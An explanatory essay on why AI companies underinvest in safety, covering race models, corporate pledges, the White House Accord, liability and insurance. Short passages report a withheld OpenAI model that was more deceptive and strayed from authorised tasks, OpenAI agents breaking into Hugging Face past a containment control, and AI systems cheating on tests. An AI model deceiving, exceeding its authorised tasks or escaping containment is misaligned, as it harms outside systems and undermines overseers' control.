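How concerned people appear to be about AI depends heavily on how pollsters ask, since agreeing with a survey statement takes no effort. In a 2023 survey, 72% agreed that AI safety was one of the most important issues in the world, and 48% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction (*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024)). But Elsey and Moss, of the research group Rethink Priorities, used a June 2023 poll to estimate that most American adults did not actively worry about AI's negative effects.

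Coleman and colleagues found the same pattern for extinction in general. When asked about it alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority". Another group, asked to rank eight issues, placed it sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Its rankings varied more than those of any other issue, so quite a few people must have put it near the top.

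People's behaviour matches the rankings better than it matches the worry. About a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day, although more adults expect AI to harm society than to benefit it, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The two can be consistent, because someone who gives up a chatbot loses a useful tool without making AI safer. They could sensibly keep using it while wanting a law that applies to everyone.

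### People who take up the work

In experiments by Schubert and colleagues, the public differed most strongly from people who call existential risk their most important cause. In the basic version, 24 of the 28 people in the second group who ranked the outcomes as expected thought extinction was far worse than near-extinction. The researchers suggest that this belief may be a key motive for taking up the work. But they recruited the group through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, where people often discuss Parfit's argument. Some participants may have joined these communities for other reasons and adopted the belief later.

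Many people come across these arguments through friends. In Rethink Priorities' regular surveys of effective altruists, respondents often say that a personal contact or 80,000 Hours introduced them to the movement or drew them further in. In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people whom it expected to do valuable work on the long-term future. On average, they had first come across these ideas at about age 20. Most people that age have not yet built a career, so they have less to lose by choosing an unusual one than an established scientist has by changing fields.

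Such surveys miss everyone who heard the same arguments and did nothing. Vael Gates came closer to a fair sample by interviewing 97 AI researchers in 2022, most of them chosen from researchers with papers at two large conferences. Several months later, about half of those who replied to a follow-up said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only about one in seven had done anything new at work because of it.

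Arkose, a nonprofit, held individual calls with 311 machine learning professionals to help them move into AI safety research. Only about half gave feedback, which they did immediately after the call, and 78% of those said the call had sped up their involvement. That is roughly four in ten of all participants. Arkose closed in 2025 for lack of funding.

New evidence sometimes persuades people whom older arguments did not. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He had thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but changed his mind after seeing how quickly language models were improving.

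Personal fit also matters. 80,000 Hours tells readers to look for work they could be unusually good at, so someone can accept the whole case for pandemic prevention and still reasonably decide to do something else.

Pay and status have become stronger reasons to work on AI safety. People who joined a small institute in the early 2000s were entering a field that most academics ignored. Today the leading AI companies pay their safety researchers very well, and the main conferences regularly cover AI safety. This attracts more people but makes their motives harder to judge. Someone who takes a well-paid safety job may care deeply about preventing extinction or may simply like the work, and could do it well in either case.

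### Whose priorities?

In *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), two researchers from institutes that study existential risk argued that a small and unusual group sets the field's priorities. They thought the field's most influential work rested on three uncommon beliefs: that technology should transform human nature, that we should maximise the total amount of wellbeing, and that the far future matters most. The second belief is a form of consequentialism, a broad family of theories that fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey favoured. Cremer and Kemp also pointed out that much of the money came from a few technology billionaires, which is still true.

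Cremer and Kemp's main example is Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Under that definition, a permanent halt in technological progress would be an existential catastrophe even if people went on to live sustainably and fairly for a billion years. Most people would probably not put that future in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp recommend that researchers study the causes of extinction separately from its ethics, and that the public have more say in what the field recommends.

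The field draws on a narrow group. About two-thirds of respondents to the 2022 survey of effective altruists were men, and three-quarters were white. In the small group that Schubert and colleagues recruited, only 14% were women.

Cremer and Kemp accept that a view can be unrepresentative and still be right. The case for spending more doesn't depend on unusual values. Shulman and Thornley base their case on the cost-benefit tests governments already use, and Coleman's participants wanted the world to spend far more on preventing extinction than they thought it was spending.

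This reply is more convincing about the size of the total budget than about how to spend it. Someone who shares the public's usual view that most of the harm lies in the immediate deaths would fund vaccines and early warning, which could save people in catastrophes of many sizes, while someone who agrees with Parfit would spend more on refuges. A funder's values can therefore determine which projects go ahead, and this matters more when one couple supplies so much of the money.

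## Why do companies invest too little in reducing distant risks?

A company that spends money to make something safer usually hopes to earn it back. This is harder to do when the danger is distant, because the benefit comes late and goes mostly to people who never pay the company. The best evidence on the effect of delay comes from drug companies, because their clinical trials leave a record of which projects they chose.

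### The patent clock

In about five years, American regulators approved eight new drugs for lung cancer, all because they helped patients with the most advanced form of the disease. One of them, Avastin, raised these patients' average survival from 10.3 months to 12.3. Budish, Roin and Williams noted in *Do Firms Underinvest In Long-Term Research?* (2014) that regulators had never approved a drug to prevent lung cancer.

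To get a cancer drug approved, a company usually has to show that patients who take it live longer. With advanced cancer it can show this quickly, but with early-stage cancer it may need ten years or more. Companies normally file for a patent soon after they discover a drug, and the patent lasts 20 years from the filing date. A long trial therefore leaves the company less time to sell the drug without competition.

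Suppose two drugs would each earn $100 million a year until their 20-year patents expire, and nothing afterwards. One reaches the market five years after its maker files for the patent and the other after 15, so the first earns $1.5 billion and the second $500 million. If the company discounts future income at 10% a year, those earnings are worth about $470 million and $90 million at the time of filing. American law can restore up to five years of lost patent time, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Patients lose much less from the delay than the company does, because they can keep using the second drug after its patent expires.

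A shortage of early-stage drugs doesn't prove that companies neglect them, because prevention may be scientifically harder, or demand may be greater for drugs against the deadliest cancers. To separate these explanations, Budish and colleagues looked for cancers where early-stage trials were not especially slow. They found leukaemias and lymphomas, as the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) describes. For these blood cancers, regulators routinely accept white blood cell counts as a sign that a drug works. The counts serve as a surrogate endpoint, a measure that predicts survival before anyone can observe it.

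Companies invested more where trials were shorter. According to the think tank IFP, regulators relied on surrogate endpoints, which shorten trials, in 92% of approvals for blood cancers and 53% of those for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending. Budish and colleagues estimated that cutting a year from the time a drug takes to reach the market raises research spending by 7% to 23%. Improvements in survival also followed trial length. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the milder and the deadlier blood cancers, but for other cancers most of the improvement was among the deadliest.

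They then estimated how many years of life patients lost because of the delays. Williams (2019), in *What inventions are we missing?*, puts the loss at 1.07 years per patient, or 890,000 years among Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003. At $100,000 a year, that is worth $89 billion. The estimate assumes that outcomes for other early-stage cancers would have improved as much as those for the milder blood cancers if their trials had been as short. Blood cancers may be easier to treat, so the size of the loss is less certain than the finding that companies prefer short trials.

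It is also unclear how much of that preference comes from patents and how much from impatience. Williams warns that the estimates "cannot speak directly to patents", and takes them as evidence for using more surrogate endpoints and subsidising slow research. Publicly funded researchers also run fewer trials when results take longer, but the medical news site MDedge reports that the drop is significantly bigger for privately funded trials. This suggests that commercial incentives explain part of the drop in private trials, since a public funder doesn't need to sell the drug before its patent runs out.

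There are few good early measures of whether work on existential risk is succeeding. An AI company can count how often its system cheats on a test, for example, but nobody knows how well that count predicts the chance of a catastrophe.

### Why a vaccine can earn less than a drug

Prevention can also be less profitable than treatment, even when it is just as quick to develop. People buy a vaccine before they know whether they will catch a disease, but they buy a drug once they have it. Kremer and Snyder (2015) show in *Preventives Versus Treatments* that this makes it harder for vaccine sellers to charge each customer what the product is worth to them.

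Suppose each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to be cured of a disease. A hundred of them have a 50% chance of catching it, and the other 900 have a 5% chance. On average 95 fall ill, so a company with a cure earns $950,000. A vaccine is worth $5,000 to each person in the first group and $500 to each person in the second. The company earns $500,000 whether it charges $5,000 and sells 100 doses or charges $500 and sells 1,000. If each product costs $700,000 to develop, the company will develop the cure but not the vaccine, although each is worth $950,000 to the public.

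The gap comes entirely from the uneven risk. If all 1,000 people had a 9.5% chance of catching the disease, the company could sell each of them a vaccine for $950 and earn as much as it would from the cure.

In an earlier version of their paper, Kremer and Snyder estimated that an HIV vaccine would bring in only half as much revenue as a drug in the United States, where HIV risk is very uneven. They also found that companies were less likely to develop vaccines for diseases with uneven risk, but no less likely to develop drugs for them. A follow-up, *Preventives Versus Treatments Redux*, put the potential loss from this bias against vaccines at 62% of what the world would gain from curing HIV.

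This problem arises even with extinction risks, which threaten everyone about equally. People pay according to the risk they think they face, and their estimates of extinction risk vary widely. A company selling protective masks for use in an engineered pandemic would have to choose between a high price that only the most worried would pay and a low price for everyone.

A government or donor can offset the vaccine's disadvantage with an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product at a set price if somebody develops it. In the example, a promise to pay $950 for each of 1,000 doses would make the vaccine as profitable as the cure. Everyone would get a dose, and the buyer would owe nothing if nobody developed the vaccine.

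*Making Practical Markets for Vaccines*, a critique of an early proposal for a $3 billion commitment, doubts that such promises lead to much new research. It cites the economist Amy Finkelstein's estimate that companies spend about 6 cents more a year on research for each extra $1 of yearly revenue they expect from a vaccine. By its account, only large companies responded, by testing vaccines they had already discovered. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation made the first big commitment, promising $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of childhood pneumonia. That commitment doesn't settle whether such promises lead to new research, because companies already had suitable vaccines at a late stage of development.

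The buyer also has to describe the product before it exists. Officials can specify how many infections a vaccine must prevent, but nobody can yet write a comparable specification for a safe AI system.

### Cutting safety to win

Even a company with no rivals would spend too little on preventing extinction if it considered only its own losses. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion, about the value of Anthropic when it went public, creates a 1% risk that everyone dies. Its shareholders' expected loss is $15 billion. At Jones's value of $10 million a life, the same risk costs Americans about $34 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much.

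Competition makes the problem worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build a powerful AI system. Each team chooses how careful to be, and less careful teams are more likely to win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that the chance of a disaster then depends on how careful the winner was, and that a disaster would leave every team with nothing.

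Suppose two equally capable companies compete for a prize of $100 billion. The chance of disaster is 10% if the winner has been careful and 20% if it has cut safety. A company that cuts safety while its rival stays careful raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%. The table shows what the first company can expect to earn.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | $45 billion | $27 billion |
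| Company cuts safety | $56 billion | $40 billion |

Each company earns more by cutting safety, whatever its rival does. Both therefore cut it, which leaves each with $40 billion instead of $45 billion and doubles the risk of disaster. If they had agreed beforehand to split the prize equally, a company that cut safety alone would expect $41.5 billion instead of $45 billion, so neither would do it. This is the reasoning behind a windfall clause, in which companies promise to share extreme profits from AI.

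### Three companies and one catastrophe

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a race between three AI companies. The race begins when AI systems can do the work of machine learning engineers, and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field.

Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. It spends another 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A company that puts more into capability research gets to the end sooner.

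The danger rises as models become more capable, especially when they improve quickly, and falls as safety researchers learn more. If the companies slow down, researchers have learned more by the time each new level of capability arrives, but the world spends longer exposed to existing models. With Gan's figures, the extra research reduces the danger by more than the longer exposure adds to it. A catastrophe at any one of the three companies destroys the value of all three.

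Half of the industry's value goes to one company, and arriving early improves the odds of winning it. Arriving a year before two evenly matched rivals raises a company's chance from one in three to 55%.

Now consider a company that could slow down by a month. It would lose 0.25% of its expected value by waiting longer for its profits, and another 2.5% because it would be less likely to win the prize. In return the world would be safer, but only from that company's models, which create a third of the danger. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if a month's delay by all three companies would raise the chance of survival by about three times 2.75%, or 8.3%. In general, a company accepts the delay if

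V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where V is the reduction in total hazard from a month's delay by everyone, N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is how strongly a month's lead improves the odds (7.5%), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (a half).

If one rule slowed all three companies equally, no company's odds of winning would change, and the danger from all three would fall. The companies would then gain from any month of delay that raised the chance of survival by more than 0.25%.

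| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each company counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Separate choices, but no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The rule in the last row would maximise the companies' joint profits. It does not account for the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else or for what customers would lose by waiting.

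Removing the reward for arriving early lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, which is 91% of the 69-point reduction that a common rule would achieve. If the companies already counted all the danger they create, removing the reward would account for only 39% of that reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%. The shares differ because the reward and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives every benefit of speed, including better odds of the prize, three times the weight it should have. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average share due to the reward falls to 44%.

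One company slowing down alone reduces risk much less than a common rule would. If it cuts the share of its computing power used for research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve. A promise by all three companies to slow down would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

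Doing more safety research is only a partial substitute for slowing down. If every company put 25% of its computing power into safety research, the racing companies would raise capability research to 75% in response, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%. Adding a common rule would lower that chance to 4%. With safety research at its original 5%, a rule that allowed at most a year's delay would lower the chance to 47%, which is less of an improvement than the 69-month version would bring.

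Gan did not estimate any of these figures from data. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed many of the others. For example, Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then made the contest just strong enough for them to choose that share. The contest's large role therefore partly follows from that assumption.

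The method also fails for some plausible inputs. If the race would take less than about 13 months at full speed, no contest, however strong, makes companies settle on half. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, they would spend more than half even without a prize. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates are below 12%, though the survey didn't cover a race at full speed. Gan's model is therefore more useful for explaining why a common rule would achieve more than one company's restraint than for estimating how many months the rule would add.

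### If companies published everything

Gan also finds that the race would disappear if every company published its capability findings immediately and in full. All three would then have the same knowledge, so none could get ahead and gain an advantage by arriving early. Each company's research would also speed up the other two and add to the danger they all face. Each company would then weigh the costs and benefits of more research in the same proportion as the whole industry, and would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule.

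This result holds only if companies publish all their research without delay. If they publish late, each has a head start until it does, which brings back part of the contest. If they can keep some research private, they have a reason to race on that part, so someone would have to check that they were holding nothing back. Monitoring how much computing power a company uses for safety would not have the same effect as publishing, because it doesn't reveal the company's findings.

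The model also includes only three companies. In practice, foreign rivals and people who wanted to misuse the findings could read them too. Most open releases today are far from what Gan describes, since companies usually publish a finished model and keep much of the research behind it private.

### When rivals can respond

In Gan's model, each company chooses a level of research and sticks to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time, and each can see what the other is doing. They face no risk as long as they stay within a limit that rises as safety research advances.

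Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a company's own profits by 10% and lowers its rival's by 6%, and that the safe limit rises at half of full speed. If both companies race, their profits grow by 4% a year, and if both stay at the limit, by 2%. The outcome depends on the yearly risk of disaster from racing:

- **Below 2%**, racing is worth the risk to both companies, and no agreement to stay at the limit will last.
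- **Between 2% and 5%**, both would be better off at the limit, but each will race if it expects the other to. Either outcome can last.
- **Above 5%**, a company in the lead gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. It gives up 5% of profit growth a year to avoid a larger risk, so a permanent race cannot last.

Companies might therefore slow down without a regulator if racing is dangerous enough to them. But these thresholds are based only on the companies' own profits. In this example, the companies would race even at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, which almost everyone else would find intolerable.

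Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a lead before its rival notices. With the same figures and a 3% risk, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that a company would gain from cheating only if it could hide its progress for almost 12 years. With a 2.1% risk, 14 months would be enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help by revealing progress before a model's release.

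In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a company that stops cannot start again, so it wants to be sure that its rival will stop too. If companies find out too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may keep going until disaster strikes. They may also keep going if each thinks the other is probably the kind of company that never stops. But finding out faster can do harm, because each company then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

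Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that, in their model, teams that know more about their position in the race may take more risks. The teams choose their level of safety only once, so they cannot use what they learn to enforce an agreement. Transparency is more useful when companies can see a rival speed up and can respond to it.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which dividing the same resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. With enough competitors, companies in the model keep racing even when they expect the result to be bad for them.

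Suppose two companies are racing, with a 30% chance of a disaster that would cost every company $100 billion. A third company that stays out has an expected loss of $30 billion. If it joins, the chance of disaster rises to 35%, but it also gets a one in three chance of a $60 billion prize if there is no disaster. Its expected loss falls to $22 billion, so it joins. All three would be better off if nobody raced. This may be one reason the head of an AI company would call for regulation while continuing to build the technology.

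The models differ on whether rivals slow down when one company does. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down when one company credibly commits to doing so. In Gan's model, if one company slows a little, its rivals also slow when the prize is large compared with what every company keeps anyway, but speed up when it is small. Nobody has good data on how AI companies would respond, so a company cannot be confident that others will follow its example.

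Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving companies more resources can make AI safer when there are few competitors, because each company can put more into both safety and speed. With many competitors, the extra resources make the race more dangerous.

### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also lead companies to spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells several competing businesses access to its AI, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

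Each agency can pay for extra training to make such mistakes rarer, which lowers its costs and lets it take business from the others. Because the agencies all do this, they generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. Companies in Gan's model race because arriving early takes the prize from their rivals, but here the same motive favours safety because safer agencies win business.

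The AI company itself may spend too little on safety. Its safety work benefits every agency, but it has to bargain with each one over fees and cannot collect the full value of the improvement. A legal minimum standard raises safety spending in the model, although a very strict one could slow AI adoption or drive the company out of the market.

Tsoy's model covers small, frequent mistakes that become steadily rarer with more training data and whose harm falls on the business using the chatbot. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophes. Many harms from AI fall on people other than the business using it. If someone uses a chatbot to plan an attack on a hospital's computers, the victims may have no dealings with the company that made the chatbot, so they cannot punish it by taking their business elsewhere.

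## What have AI companies done, and what could change their incentives?

In models of the AI race, companies move faster and take less care than would be best even for themselves. Outsiders can check only part of this prediction. AI companies announce delays and sign public promises, but no leading company regularly publishes what share of its staff or computing power it devotes to safety.

### Safety's share of published research

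*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) estimates what share of three companies' published research is about safety and how that share has changed over time. The sample had 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, and counted anything above 50% as safety research.

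Anthropic's share fell, OpenAI's rose, and DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dates mostly from around 2023, and that someone judging by recent output alone might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

The data are too weak for such a ranking. The companies' margins of error overlap or nearly overlap, and the study counts a short post as much as a year's work. Forum readers pointed out that the study missed a separate blog where Anthropic posts much of its safety work. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its share.

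Secrecy is a deeper problem, because companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a company has 100 projects, 20 of them on safety, and publishes all 20 but only 5 of the other 80. Safety is then 80% of its publications but only 20% of its work. If it starts publishing 20 of the others, safety falls to 50% of its publications, even though the company is doing the same work. Anthropic's decline could have a similar cause, since Finke notes that its product teams may simply have become more vocal.

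Figures for staff and computing power would be more useful, but they would also need a clear definition of safety work. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far.

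The promise was smaller than it sounds because it was for a fifth of the computing power the company had at the time. If a company's computing power doubles every year, a fifth of its current total will be only 1.25% of its total in four years.

People who spoke to Fortune in May 2024 said the team never came close to getting its 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

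Nobody outside OpenAI could have checked whether it was keeping the promise. A pledge of a specific number of chip-hours per quarter, confirmed by an auditor, would have been much harder to abandon quietly.

### A withheld model and a late training run

To judge whether a company's restraint is sincere, we can ask what an insincere company would lose by showing the same restraint. Economists call an action a costly signal if only someone sincere would find it worth taking.

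In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters, The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

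OpenAI probably lost sales by going without a new model for several weeks. But customers don't want a deceptive model, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months before, so another incident could have been very expensive. The decision shows that test results can lead OpenAI to stop a release, but not that it would hold back a dangerous model that customers liked, or stop its own staff from using one.

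Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a different kind of restraint on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) its next model by at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

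The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used, gave a median forecast that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

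Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since a delay can shrink Anthropic's lead while giving the world very little extra time. It is hard to know how much of its lead Anthropic lost. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the news, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) cites in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. The rise added more than $100 billion to the company's value, so investors don't seem to have expected a large loss.

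Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table shows how much time each rule would gain if companies followed it throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the others come from Lifland.

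| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The gains are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from versions of the same forecasting model, so they don't independently confirm each other. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might provide "an extra year or two". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day offer so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless.

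Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given up much money. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering, which went ahead in November. OpenAI postponed its own offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". The wait was less costly because OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

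Calls for regulation are even harder to interpret, because a rule that slowed everyone would appeal both to a company trapped in a race and to a market leader that feared cheaper competitors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big American companies are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. Amodei supports export controls, which make it harder for Chinese companies to get advanced chips. But he would also let the government block training runs at companies like Anthropic, which would hurt the leaders more than a small rival.

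Amodei argues that responsible behaviour can also benefit a company. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The only evidence for this is his account. If he is right, such practices are weaker evidence of sincerity because they help Anthropic recruit, but they are more likely to last for the same reason.

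### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of protection that it asks companies to set up:

- controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other systems
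- an internal team that checks the controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the teams' and auditors' reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), it sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, adds that each company can decide how much oversight it needs. The accord also puts no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race, though the audits could still make each company more careful.

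Signing the voluntary White House AI safety accord required little change from the companies, which had already adopted several of its practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). They had also learned that such practices can fail, since the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had got past a control meant to keep it off the internet. The year before, 12 companies had published or updated plans for managing the risks of advanced AI, and most such measures were also voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

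Amodei called the accord "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write common standards, and the text allows for later laws. If those standards become law, the accord will have been useful. But it could also make legislation less likely, by giving Congress a reason to think that the companies are already dealing with the problem.

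### Can the companies agree to slow down?

Competitors who agree to produce less usually break antitrust law, because customers then pay more for a worse product. Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to any private agreement among AI companies to slow down.

Amodei first called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported his call the same day (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic and the other three companies, arguing that these statements amounted to an illegal agreement. To win, the subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, since rivals can legally reach the same view separately.

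A shared slowdown would make AI safer if the race models are right, but it would also let the companies spend less on research while charging the same prices. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks on safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption, most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

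A law that limits every company's speed avoids this problem, because obeying it doesn't require them to agree on anything.

### Making companies pay for the harm they cause

If companies had to pay for all the harm they did, they would buy every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) why this fails when a disaster would cost more than a company owns. The company cannot lose more than it has, so it ignores the rest of the damage.

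Suppose an AI company worth $1.5 trillion runs a 1% yearly risk of causing a disaster that would do $16 trillion of damage, about what Covid-19 cost the United States. By spending $20 billion a year, it could halve the risk and prevent an average of $80 billion of damage a year. But the company can't pay out more than it is worth, so halving the risk would save it only $7.5 billion a year in expected compensation, and it doesn't spend the money.

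Liability works somewhat better if companies owe nothing when they have taken reasonable care. Taking care then saves the company its whole expected bill of $15 billion instead of half of it, so the company would pay for a $10 billion precaution, but still not a $20 billion one. This rule depends on courts knowing what reasonable care is, and AI safety experts do not yet agree on that.

Liability gives a company no extra incentive to prevent a disaster that would ruin it even without lawsuits, because it would have nothing more to lose in court. It also adds no incentive to prevent human extinction, since no lawsuits could follow.

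The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed charging companies extra for small accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose one in every 1,000 accidents of a certain kind becomes the $16 trillion disaster. The company could pay only $1.5 trillion of that, but charging it an extra $14.5 billion for each of the 999 smaller accidents would make up the difference. The company could afford that charge, so the threat of having to pay it would be credible. The hard part is estimating the 1 in 1,000, because there is no record of such disasters.

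### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make companies less careful, because the insurer will pay for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. But paying for accidents also gives the insurer a reason to prevent them. It can charge risky customers more, inspect them, require safety measures or refuse to cover them.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews cases in which insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweighed moral hazard and cases in which they did not. Some insurers have enforced safety codes, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter laws. Others have charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and so has an interest in the answer, though the company did not fund the research.

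Trout expects insurance to help most with rare disasters that hurt people other than a company's customers. Customers already punish companies for ordinary faults, whereas overconfident founders may ignore a disaster that has never happened. But Trout doubts that the right kind of insurance will appear unless the law requires it, and recommends a law with these features:

- **It covers only catastrophes.** Insurers usually exclude these from ordinary policies, and a broad requirement would draw their attention to routine claims.
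- **It encourages a single specialised insurer.** Such an insurer would not have to cut its prices or relax its standards to keep customers from leaving for a rival.
- **The AI companies preferably own that insurer together.** A serious accident at one would then cost the others money, so they would have a reason to watch each other.
- **No company can use an insurer that it alone owns.** It would only be moving its own money from one account to another.

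A shared insurer would also have a reason to pay for safety research that no single company would fund, because it would benefit from discoveries that made all its members safer.

Insurance can't supply enough money to solve Shavell's problem. American nuclear power companies must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a major accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, a thousandth of the damage in the example. The largest AI companies are already worth far more than that. For them, the main benefit of insurance would be that an insurer with its own money at stake would inspect them and could refuse cover. But the insurer would have no financial reason to worry about extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim.

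### Rules that bind every company

A limit on the pace of AI development that applies to every company reduces the incentive to race, because no company falls behind the others by obeying it. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies say that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

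Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside each company with roughly the same access as its employees. It would also impose the 60- to 90-day wait and let the government block dangerous training runs and releases. Lifland supports most of this, but would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research than let that research continue as long as safety keeps up with capability. A cap would be easier to enforce, since inspectors can count chips more reliably than they can judge whether a new model is safe.

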